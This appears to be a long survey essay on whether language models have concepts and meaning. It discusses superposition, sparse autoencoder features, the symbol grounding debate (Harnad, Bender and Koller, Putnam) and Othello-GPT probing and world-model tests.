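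Fodor argued that learning a concept requires testing guesses about what it applies to, and that nobody can make such a guess without already having the concept. He concluded that concepts can't be learned. In *The Building Blocks of Thought* (2024), Laurence and Margolis reject this extreme nativism, though they think many concepts are innate. A trained network shows that a system can acquire a new way of classifying things from examples, which is most of what people ordinarily mean by learning a concept. But it isn't a clean counterexample to Fodor's argument, because gradient descent doesn't test guesses in his sense.

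### More features than units

Researchers who study language models usually look for features as directions in the space of activations. The further the activations extend in the direction for "about France", the more strongly that feature is present. The chess probe measured such a direction, along which unit 1's activation rises and unit 2's falls.

Two units have room for only two perpendicular directions, but they can represent more than two features if the features seldom occur together. This is called superposition. Suppose two units have to record whether a text is about chess, cooking or France. The network can give each topic a direction 120 degrees from the other two: (1, 0) for chess, (−0.5, 0.87) for cooking and (−0.5, −0.87) for France. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching component of the feature's direction, adds the products and treats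 a negative total as zero.

| Text is about | Activations | Chess | Cooking | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooking | −0.5, 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| France | −0.5, −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chess and cooking | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The arrangement works perfectly when a text has only one topic. When a text has two topics, each registers at half strength, and when it has all three, none registers. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic found that small networks learn arrangements like this when features are rarely active, but keep only the most important features when many are often active together. Larger layers have room for huge numbers of almost perpendicular directions, so the features interfere less.

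Superposition makes single units misleading. Unit 1's activation rises for chess and falls for both cooking and France, so examining it alone would reveal no sensible concept. Researchers have to find the right directions in activation space before they can look for Fodor's atoms or Rosch's prototypes.

### What sparse autoencoders have found

A sparse autoencoder converts a network's activations into a long list of strengths, *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, none of them negative. It then tries to rebuild the activations by multiplying each item's direction by its strength and adding the results. Training minimises

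(squared error in the rebuilt activations) + λ × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

where λ sets how much it costs to use an item. The cost pushes the autoencoder to describe each set of activations with few items. Given three items and texts that are mostly about one topic, it should find the directions for chess, cooking and France.

In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature activated for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for photographs of it, although they had trained the autoencoder only on activations from text. Its neighbours included features for Alcatraz and the 1906 San Francisco earthquake. When they set the feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model produced text that identified it as the bridge.

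In 2025 Jack Lindsey's group asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym for "small" in each language.

A feature that responds to the same bridge in any language, or in a picture, looks a lot like one of Fodor's atomic concepts. Gärdenfors would expect the features closest to it to represent related things, and they do. Fodor could answer that these neighbours reflect information the model has learned about the bridge rather than what the feature refers to.

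Kiho Park and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models represent categories in a hierarchy. In a simplified example, "animal" might be (2, 0), "bird" (2, 1) and "mammal" (2, −1). The step from "animal" to "bird" is perpendicular to "animal", so changing "bird" to "mammal" leaves the "animal" part unchanged. This resembles the traditional way of defining a thing, by its general kind and what sets it apart from others of that kind. But Satvik Golechha and colleagues found much the same geometry among unrelated words. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular, so the pattern is weak evidence that models represent concepts as definitions.

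The days of the week provide better evidence for Gärdenfors. In 2024 Joshua Engels, Max Tegmark and colleagues found that language models represent the days as points in order around a circle, with Sunday between Saturday and Monday. When they changed a day's position on the circle in two of the models, the models tended to change their answers to match on questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. A single direction can't represent a circle. A straight line between two distant days also passes near the centre, which doesn't correspond to any day, so "between" has to mean between them around the circle. Gärdenfors's theory already allows for this, because hues also form a circle.

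Whether a network relies on exemplars can depend on how it learned. In 2022 Stephanie Chan and colleagues tested transformers on items that a simple rule would classify clearly but that resembled examples of both categories. Small transformers tended to follow the rule when they had learned the categories during training, and to go by resemblance when the examples were only in the prompt. Language models were more inclined than the small transformers to follow the rule when the examples were in the prompt. This fits the view that categorization relies on different kinds of information on different occasions.

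### How models and people group things

The largest comparison of human and model categories bears mainly on prototypes. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) used 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic studies by Rosch and others, in which people had rated how typical each item was. It compared these categories with the embeddings of more than 40 models, meaning the activations that stand for each word. An algorithm sorted the embeddings into as many groups as people used. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the human categories, the models' best layers scored about 0.55. BERT, a model from 2018, scored 0.60, matching some models a hundred times its size. The older and much simpler Word2Vec did about as well as recent models. Broad categories therefore seem fairly easy to learn from which words occur together.

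Shani and colleagues tested whether models capture typicality by measuring how close each item's embedding was to that of its category's name. If a model captures typicality, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. Shani's group concluded that models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss their internal structure.

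The test may have used the wrong distance. A prototype summarizes birds, but the embedding of the word "bird" needn't, so it would be fairer to compare "robin" with the average of all the birds. The measure was also symmetric, whereas Amos Tversky found in 1977 that people consider North Korea more similar to China than China is to North Korea. In 2026 Moussa Doumbouya, Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Manning published a network design based on Tversky's account of similarity. As Poldrack notes of brain recordings, there is no single correct space in which to compare patterns of activity. A model may also contain information about typicality that this measure misses. Tom Heyman and Geert Heyman found that when they asked ChatGPT for typicality ratings, it gave ratings much like people's, though its training data may have included published ratings.

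Shani's group also argued that models group words more efficiently than people do but lose nuance. They scored each grouping by how finely it divided the items and how far the items lay from the centre of their group. The models' groupings scored better than the human categories. But the researchers measured distance in the models' own embeddings, and they produced the models' groupings with an algorithm that works by reducing those distances. Human categories were therefore unlikely to score better, so the result is weak evidence about how efficient people's concepts are.

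### Features that change with the method

The evidence from sparse autoencoders has a more basic problem. Suppose many texts are about both chess and cooking. An autoencoder can describe each text with two items of strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single item in the combined direction, (0.5, 0.87), would describe the text equally well for a penalty of λ. An autoencoder with a spare item may therefore learn a "chess and cooking" feature, even though the network represents the topics separately.

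Researchers have found several problems like this in real models. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A larger autoencoder split it into three. In 2024 David Chanin and colleagues found a feature for words starting with S that stayed inactive for "short", because a separate feature for "short" had absorbed the information that the word starts with S. In 2025 Patrick Leask and colleagues broke a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", which counts against the idea that features are indivisible.

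Even repeating the same procedure can produce a different set of features. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from different random starting points, and in one case only about 30% of the features matched. Thomas Heap and colleagues found the same year that autoencoders also produced seemingly interpretable features from transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing.

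These faults may lie in the autoencoders rather than the networks, so they don't show that the networks lack concepts. But they do make a list of separate features poor evidence for atomism, because a sparse autoencoder describes any activations as a list of separate items. It may give each day of the week its own item, and researchers will notice that the days form a circle only if they look at the items together.

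### When a feature would count as a concept

A system can sort things into categories without having concepts of those categories. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that English speakers can hear "r" and "l" as different sounds without being able to think about either one. To have a concept, a thinker must be able to combine it with other concepts and reason with it. Claude 3.5 Haiku met part of this requirement when it combined the same features for smallness with opposites in one case and synonyms in another.

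Reasoning requires more than producing the right word. Suppose researchers replace a model's features for whales with features for sharks. If the model was using a concept, its answers about lungs, gills and milk should all change. If it only writes "shark" instead of "whale", the features control little more than the word. The model passed a small test of this kind when the swap from Texas to California changed an answer that depended on the state.

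A thinker can also misapply a concept, for example by taking a bat for a bird. If a feature labelled "bird" becomes active for a bat, the model may have misclassified the bat, or the feature may stand for flying animals. Deciding between these requires a theory of content, but experiments can narrow the choice. The psychologist Frank Keil found that children say a skunk is still a skunk after it has come to look and behave like a cat. A feature that stands for skunks, rather than their appearance, should stay active through such a story. If the model classifies the animal as a cat and is then given the information that it was born a skunk, it should also drop the conclusions it based on that classification.

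Templeton's group produced something close to misapplication of a concept by manipulating a feature for errors in computer code, such as dividing by zero. When they forced the feature on for correct code, the model wrote an error message for a fault that wasn't there. When they suppressed it for faulty code, the model continued as if the code worked. In both cases, the feature's activation misrepresented the code, and the model's output followed from that misrepresentation. A mistake that the model made on its own and then corrected would be stronger evidence that it was using a concept.

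## Whether training on text alone can produce meaning

Replacing a model's features for whales with its features for sharks would show how the model uses them, but not what connects either set to animals in the sea. That connection is especially puzzling if the model learned both words from text alone. Cognitive scientists call whatever makes the connection grounding.

### The dictionary and the octopus

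Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads her only to more Chinese words, so she never reaches anything that isn't a word. If she already speaks another language, she might be able to decipher the dictionary, but Harnad thought this could work only because she already knows what many words refer to. A computer that handles symbols by their shape alone lacks that knowledge.

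Unlike Searle in his Chinese room argument, Harnad thought engineers could solve the problem. He proposed connecting some of a computer's symbols to its sensors, and expected neural networks to be good at learning which sensory patterns go with which category. A system that can recognise horses and stripes could then learn from words alone that a zebra is a striped horse.

Harnad's premise is that definitions can't supply all of a system's meanings, because some words must connect directly to things. In *Vector Grounding*, Harnad (2023) estimated that only about 1,000 words need this connection, since he and his colleagues had found that roughly that many are enough to define every other word in a dictionary.

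Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument about language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on neighbouring islands talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and poses as one islander to the other, although it has never seen anything they talk about. Bender and Koller thought the octopus could manage small talk but would fail if the islander asked how to fend off a bear with some sticks.

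Bender and Koller imagined an octopus that learns language by eavesdropping and is exposed when it cannot give advice about a bear attack. As a prediction about language models, this has not held up, since they now give sensible advice about bears. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, therefore retell the story with an octopus that might never be exposed. The comparison with language models is somewhat unfair to Bender and Koller, because their octopus had overheard only two people, while a language model has trained on a large share of everything written about bears.

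Their main argument didn't depend on the prediction. They defined meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, and those intentions are usually about things outside language. They assumed that text contains only the expressions, and concluded that no amount of it could teach a learner how expressions relate to intentions. They compared this to training a system on Java programs without the programs' outputs. They allowed that some program files include tests, which state the expected output for a given input, and that these would supply part of what was missing.

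### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière found that people use "grounding" for five different things.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | The system's representations of how dogs look, sound and feel |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation takes "dog" to mean |
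| Epistemic | Stored information about dogs, as in a database |

They argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question. Connecting the word "dog" to a stored picture of a dog leaves open what makes the picture a picture of a dog. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but thinks the problem is still unsolved.

Harnad replied that they had missed his point. He agrees that words must connect with the things they refer to, but he thinks the connection consists in being able to recognise and handle those things. The dictionary argument therefore assumes that meaning requires referential grounding and that a system can get this grounding only through its own senses and actions. In the octopus argument, meaning also requires a connection with speakers' intentions. Someone who rejects Bender and Koller's definition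 of meaning can therefore dismiss the octopus argument but still has to answer the dictionary argument.

### Meaning from relations among concepts

In 2022 Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that a system can have meanings without referential grounding. On their view, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Knowing what "bachelor" means is largely a matter of connecting it with "unmarried" and "man" and drawing the right conclusions. Reference isn't enough for meaning, because "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but mean different things. Reference doesn't seem necessary either, since "unicorn" is meaningful even though there are no unicorns.

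If they are right, a dictionary's circularity is no objection, because meaning consists of a web of relations. They also said that nobody can tell from a model's design or its training data whether it has meanings, and that one has to examine how its internal states relate to each other.

The standard objection to explaining meaning by conceptual role comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. He imagined a planet exactly like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a substance other than H₂O that looks and tastes the same. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, "water" played the same role in both populations' thinking, yet it referred to different liquids. So conceptual role doesn't determine what a word refers to. Defenders of conceptual role can accept this and treat reference as a separate matter, which is roughly what Piantadosi and Hill do. But then their theory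 covers only part of meaning and leaves out reference, which is the part Harnad was asking about.

### Reference borrowed from other people

Putnam also admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because he belonged to a community in which some people can tell them apart. In 2023 Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this idea to language models. Each "elm" in a model's training data, which Bender and Koller describe as mere form, traces back through other people's uses of the word to actual trees. A model that continues the practice of using the word may refer to elms too.

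Mandelkern and Linzen thought that whether the words of a model trained only on text have meaning depends on whether the model belongs to our speech community. A child who has just picked up the word "elm" belongs, but an ant that happens to trace it in the sand doesn't. It is hard to say what the child has that the ant lacks without requiring more than a model could have. If belonging requires an intention to use the word as other people do, the model needs that intention too.

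Harnad would say that all borrowed reference must trace back to someone's direct experience. A person blind from birth can learn a great deal about colour from sighted people, but she understands what they tell her because she has grounded enough other words in her own experience. This is a good account of how blind people understand colour words, but it doesn't refute Mandelkern and Linzen, who claim only that the model's words refer, not that the model understands them.

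In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) develop a version of borrowed reference that doesn't require the model to have intentions. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier and is copied by accident, the copy still refers to Shakespeare because it is causally connected to what the biographer wrote. A language model might likewise be a cultural technology that passes on meanings people created.

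Models also produce sentences that nobody has written before, and copying alone can't explain what those mean. A program that draws single words at random from a library might print "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald judge that each word would keep its meaning but the sentence would have none, because only chance put the words together. A language model's sentences are intelligible because its training text was intelligible, and a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. They argue that this dependence lets a new sentence as a whole inherit meaning.

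They then raise a problem for the account. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But if nobody had ever called him that, the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text.

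Lederman and Mahowald ask whether somebody else's intentions could make the new name refer. The person who wrote the prompt might intend it to refer to whoever fits the description, but the name would seem to refer just as well if a randomly generated prompt happened to contain the same request. Readers' intentions are more promising, but relying on them risks counting too many things as meaningful. If frogs evolved to croak something like "rain" on nights before wet days, people could learn about the weather from them, but the frogs wouldn't be speaking English.

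A defender of the library view could say that the new name gets its reference from the old words around it, such as "Committee of Public Safety". But the quoted description fits Saint-Just nearly as well, since he was also on the Committee and was guillotined on the same day as Robespierre. If the name refers to Robespierre in particular, something other than the description must make it do so. A natural candidate is a state of the model. Researchers could check whether features for Robespierre were active when the model produced the name, and whether replacing them with features for Saint-Just changed the facts that followed. Lederman and Mahowald prefer a different solution, in which the model counts as having beliefs and intentions because they explain its behaviour well. That solution works only if interpretationism is true.

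### Functions acquired in training

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for reference in the model's internal states. They use a theory on which a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and evolution or learning selected it for doing so. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because that is why they have survived. Similarly, a state might have the function of carrying information about uranium, and it misrepresents uranium when it fails to do so.

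A language model's states can easily carry information about uranium, because the people who wrote its training text had learned about uranium, mostly from other people. It's harder to show that training selected those states because they carry that information. Pre-training directly scores the model on how well it predicts the next word, not on whether its states carry information about uranium.

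Coelho Mollo and Millière think the model's states get their meaning from later training. Companies often have people compare two answers and choose the better one, then adjust the model to make answers like it more likely. If people choose the more accurate answer, the model's success depends on facts about the world. Training then preserves states that help the model give true answers about uranium, for example, and these states acquire the function of tracking uranium. They can have this function even if the model is sometimes wrong, because an inaccurate answer counts as a malfunction.

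One weakness is that judges reward answers they believe are accurate, whether or not they are. If they all think bats are blind, training will favour states that lead the model to call bats blind. So the function of those states might be to track what the judges believe about bats rather than bats themselves. The judges' beliefs usually match the facts, which makes it hard to say which of the two training selected the states to track. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that children also learn from teachers who reward what they believe, and nobody concludes that the children's thoughts are about the teachers' opinions.

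The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that such a minor stage of training can't be what gives a model meaning, since models are impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive is different from having meaning. Lederman and Mahowald raise an objection similar to Grindrod's, that models without that stage also produce text that seems meaningful. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively allow that pre-training may be enough for meaning in limited domains, and cite Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves from the board game Othello.

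The view that a state's reference depends on its history has an odd consequence. If a randomly initialised model happened to have exactly the same weights as a trained one, it would produce the same text, but its states would refer to nothing because they have no history. Examining the weights alone could therefore never settle whether a model's states refer to anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Grounding does at least provide a standard for saying that a state is wrong.

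### No meaning without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has the right kind of intentions, and that language models lack them. Suppose Sita mistakes a baseball bat in a window for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else sees the baseball bat and assumes she means that. Most people would still call her statement false, so her intention seems to determine what her words meant.

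They extend this to all words. The same string of letters could belong to countless possible languages. For example, "boot" can mean part of a car in Britain but only footwear in Canada. They think intentions have to determine which language someone is using.

Something must determine whether "bat" in a sentence means the animal or the baseball bat, but it's less clear that only an intention can. Researchers could look for activations that encode the animal sense when a model writes "bat", then change them to encode the baseball sense. If the model then mentioned baseball instead of wings, its own state would have determined the sense. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could deny that this state is an intention, but they would need to say what it lacks.

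### Colours and places recovered from text

In 2021 Mostafa Abdou, Ellie Pavlick and colleagues compared the representations of colour words in models such as BERT with a colour space in which distances roughly match how different colours look to people. If the two match, "orange" should be closer to "red" than to "blue" in both. They found a significant match, better for warm colours than for cool ones. The match depended partly on how the words occur in phrases, so it may reflect habits of speech as well as colour.

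A match between distances doesn't fully determine how a map corresponds to the world. Suppose text gives the distances between three towns as 3, 4 and 5 miles. Placing the towns at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4) fits these distances, but so does placing them at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, −4). The distances don't show which map is the mirror image, or which dot is which real town. A few known locations would settle both questions.

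In 2022, Roma Patel and Pavlick tested whether GPT-3 could learn to map words to directions and colours from a few examples. Their prompts used a grid of characters to show what "left" meant, then tested the model on words such as "right". They did the same with colour names and the numerical codes that computers use for colours. The largest model extended the mapping to some words missing from the examples, while smaller models struggled. Because the model might have memorised colour codes from web pages, Patel and Pavlick also rotated the whole space, which changes the answers but keeps the relations between points. A sceptic can still object that grids and codes are just more symbols.

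In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to read the latitude and longitude of nearly 40,000 places from the activations of Llama 2 models. The best score was about 0.91, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Probes also recovered the death years of historical figures. When they left a whole region out of the probe's training, the probe tended to place that region in the right direction but at the wrong position. The model seems to represent where places are relative to one another, while the probe learns from real coordinates how to convert this into latitude and longitude.

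Much simpler methods recover some of the same information. In 2009 Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan estimated the relative positions of the 50 largest American cities from how their names occurred in newspapers. This makes the probe results weaker evidence that language models build anything like a map, but stronger evidence that text carries information about the world.

### Text models and image models

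Minyoung Huh, Phillip Isola and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared representation of the world. They gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then compared each item's nearest neighbours in the two kinds of model. The overlap was larger for better language models, but it reached only about 16%. With about 1,000 items, chance would give about 1%. Huh's group left open whether 16% is a lot.

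In 2026 Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić found that larger networks can score higher on such measures for purely statistical reasons. After they corrected for this, agreement in overall structure largely disappeared, but agreement in which items are neighbours remained.

In 2025, Dominik Schnaus, Nikita Araslanov and Daniel Cremers tested a case closer to Harnad's dictionary. They tried to match words with categories of pictures using only the distances between the words in a language model and between the categories in a vision model, with no captions to show which went together. This worked for many small sets of categories. So relations among words can sometimes be enough to work out what the words stand for, much as McCarthy argued about ciphers. Harnad could reply that the vision model had access to pictures, and that a text model alone would have nothing to match its words against.

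These results matter most to Piantadosi and Hill, whose view would be weakened if the relations inside models looked nothing like those among human concepts. They are also evidence that models meet Coelho Mollo and Millière's requirement that states carry information about the world, but they don't support their claim about what training selected. The results show, against Bender and Koller, that text reveals a good deal about the structure of what people talk about, but not that a model can recover anyone's intentions.

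Mandelkern and Linzen's position doesn't depend on the maps. Putnam referred to elms while knowing almost nothing about them, and a model that represents nothing about how colours relate to each other might refer to cyan in the same way. Even a perfect map couldn't refute Hattiangadi and Schoubye's premise that meaning requires intentions.

### Training on images and actions

The dictionary and octopus arguments both assume that the system has only words. Many current models also train on images, and some train by acting, so the assumption does not hold for them. Harnad wrote that a robot able to recognise and handle the things its words name "would have a shot" at grounding those words, provided its abilities came close to a person's.

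Coelho Mollo and Millière think that adding images to training makes little difference by itself. CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions, succeeds whenever it pairs them correctly, so its training may not select for tracking anything beyond whether a picture and caption match. They think attaching a language model to a robot with a separate controller doesn't help either. In a later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they find systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics more interesting, because training selects some of these systems' internal states for helping the robot's actions succeed.

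Training on actions can also supply information about what programs do, which Bender and Koller's Java example lacked. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described training its model R1 partly by running the programs R1 wrote against tests. This won't help the model with the meaning of "elm". Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument that models lack intentions is based partly on text-only training, so for models like R1 it would need to rely on their other reasons.

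Newer models that train on images as well as text are less useful for finding out what text alone can do. Raja Marjieh and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT models' judgments of colour similarity correlated with people's, and that GPT-4, which had also trained on images, wasn't consistently better on visual tasks. That suggests text had already supplied much of the structure. But the success of a model trained on both text and images can't show this by itself, so testing claims about text alone requires models trained only on text.

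## Othello-GPT and the theories of mental representation

Researchers can most easily check what a network has learned from text when they know exactly what the text describes. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or any picture of the board. Philosophers now often use Othello-GPT as a test case for theories of what a network's activations represent.

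In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Suppose it is Black's turn, C3 is empty, D3 holds a white disc and E3 a black one. Black may play at C3, which turns the disc on D3 black. If D3 already held a black disc, this line wouldn't make C3 a legal move. The record of a game lists only the squares where players placed discs, so a reader has to work out the colours.

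### Finding and flipping a disc

Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on games from a collection of about 140,000 played in championships. They then gave each version the start of an unfamiliar game and checked whether its top choice for the next move was legal. The network trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time and the one trained on championship games 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain this, because a network retrained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of all possible games, still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

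They then trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong. A nonlinear probe, with a hidden layer, got only 1.7% wrong at the network's best layer. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, and it got about 26% wrong.

The untrained control matters because the moves determine the board. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a powerful enough probe could read the moves from the activations and compute the board itself. An untrained network also preserves some information about the moves, but the probe couldn't recover the board from its activations.

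Interventions provide stronger evidence. Li and colleagues picked a disc and adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed to the other colour. They then compared the legal moves on the altered board with an equal number of the network's top predictions, counting both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, with an average of 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

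### Mine and yours

The linear probes had failed because the researchers trained them to detect black and white discs. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Let *m* be 1 for that player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let *t* be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc is black when *m* × *t* is 1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe can add *m* and *t* but can't multiply them, so it can't recover the colour even if the activations contain both numbers.

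Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right about 99.6% of the time at the best layer, while linear probes for colours reached only 75%. Nanda and colleagues could also flip a disc by adding the direction for "mine" to the activations, with an average of 0.10 errors in the resulting moves. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc.

The network's representation of the board doesn't explain everything it does. From about the middle of a game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler methods may be enough when few squares are empty. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite evidence from 2024 that the network combines a model of the board with a patchwork of rules of thumb. But flipping discs in the representation still changed the network's moves late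 in the game, so it was using the representation there too.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models of various designs on Othello and found that they learned very similar features of the board, so the encoding is not peculiar to one network.

### Harding's conditions for one disc

Harding's three conditions are information, use and the possibility of error. Probes show that the activation along the "mine" direction for D3 carries information about the disc there. The network also uses this information. If a researcher changes D3 from "yours" to "mine" in the example above, C3 should no longer be among the network's top moves, unless another line makes C3 legal.

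It is harder to check whether the network misrepresents the board on its own. An edited activation is wrong about the game, but a researcher caused that error. In a natural error, the probe would read "mine" for D3 when the disc is the opponent's, and the network would fail to predict C3 as a legal move for that reason. If the network predicts C3 anyway, the probe is probably at fault. At 99.6% accuracy, the probe misreads about one square in every four boards (64 × 0.004 ≈ 0.26), whereas the network's top move is illegal only once in 10,000 positions. This difference doesn't show that most misreadings are the probe's fault, because a wrong disc often doesn't affect the top move, so researchers would have to check the misreadings one by one.

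Some philosophers would drop the misrepresentation condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the possibility of misrepresentation doesn't explain anything by itself, so a test for representation can do without it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also considers the condition redundant for its own purposes. They may be right that it adds little in practice, since a state that carries imperfect information and affects behaviour will sometimes be wrong. But whether a state is wrong depends on what it is about, and under Harding's conditions the researcher has to propose what that is. The researcher can test the proposal that a state means "the disc on D3 is mine", but other proposals might also pass.

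### What the activation is about

Philosophers have proposed several ways to determine a state's content.

| Theory | A state represents |
|---|---|
| Informational | What its occurrence makes certain, or more likely |
| Causal | What causes it in the right way |
| Structural | Something whose parts are related as the system's states are |
| Teleosemantic | What evolution or learning selected it to carry information about |
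| Use-based | The condition under which the behaviour it produces succeeds |

On Fred Dretske's informational theory of 1981, a state carries the information that something is so only if, given suitable background conditions, the state makes it certain. If the probe's rare errors come from the network rather than the probe, the activation for D3 doesn't meet this standard. Later versions of the theory require only that the state make it more likely. The activation easily meets this weaker standard for the disc on D3, but it also makes it more likely that certain moves came earlier and that certain moves are now legal. The theory doesn't determine which of these the activation represents.

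On a causal theory, it is hard to identify any disc that the activation represents. Fodor argued that a horse on a dark night may make someone think "cow", but the thought is still about cows, because horses would not have this effect if cows did not. In the network trained on random games, lists of moves cause the activation, and a program generated those lists without anyone placing a disc on a board. The activation might represent the lists, or the position the program had to keep track of. For the network trained on championship games, the causes do lead back to discs that players placed. So on a causal theory, that network has the better claim to represent discs, even though probes misclassify at least 9.4% of its squares.

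Goldstein and Levinstein discuss another of Fodor's causal requirements, that a representation must affect behaviour. The interventions show that the board encoding meets this requirement, but they don't show what the encoding is about.

On a structural theory, the relations among the network's states for the 64 squares should match the relations among the squares themselves. When Li and colleagues plotted the directions their probes had learned, they found a rough grid, though a more jumbled one also appeared for the untrained network. Even a perfect grid wouldn't fully determine what each state represents. Othello's rules and starting position stay the same when the board is rotated 180 degrees, which moves D3 to E6. Resemblance alone therefore can't make an activation about D3 rather than E6, just as distances alone can't distinguish a map from its mirror image.

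Teleosemanticists have long argued about what the state that makes a frog snap at any small, dark, moving thing represents. It might represent flies, food or small dark things, since these usually occurred together in the frog's evolutionary past. Othello-GPT raises a similar question. Training favoured states that helped the network predict moves, so it might have selected an activation for tracking the disc on D3, or only for tracking whatever makes moves legal.

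A use-based theory gives the most definite answer. When the activation leads the network to leave out C3, the network is correct if the disc on D3 belongs to the player about to move. On this theory, the activation therefore represents the disc as "mine". It doesn't represent the disc as "black", because its effect is correct for a black disc on Black's turns and for a white disc on White's. But the theory gives no clear answer for discs that don't affect which moves are available, even though the probes can usually read those discs too.

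Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models meet the main conditions of the informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories. Meeting these conditions is good evidence that the models have representations of some kind, but weaker evidence about what a given activation represents, because the theories can assign it different contents.

### Tests for an incoherent world model

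A network can nearly always make legal moves without keeping track of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

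Vafa and colleagues therefore designed two tests covering longer continuations. In the compression test, two different lists of moves lead to the same position, and the network should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the lists lead to different positions, and if a continuation is legal in only one of them, the network should allow it only there. They applied these tests to both versions of Othello-GPT and to transformers trained on directions for routes through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections. The Othello results in the first two columns come from Li and colleagues. A perfect score on each test is 1.

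| Training data | Legal next step | Position read by probe | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Random walks in Manhattan | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Championship Othello | 95% | 91% | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Random Othello | 99.99% | 98% | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The probes do well on all four networks, but only the one trained on random Othello games also does well on both of the new tests. A probe can therefore find a position in a network even when the network doesn't treat that position consistently. In the compression test, a single continuation that the network allows after one list but not the other counts as a failure, so a low score doesn't mean that the network has no map at all.

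Still, the failures had practical consequences. The network trained on shortest routes gave valid directions 99% of the time. Replacing 1% of its turns with random legal ones reduced this to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%. The network trained on random walks was still right 97% of the time with half its turns replaced. Similarly, with 10% of moves replaced, the Othello network trained on championship games completed only 5% of games legally, compared with 97% for the one trained on random games.

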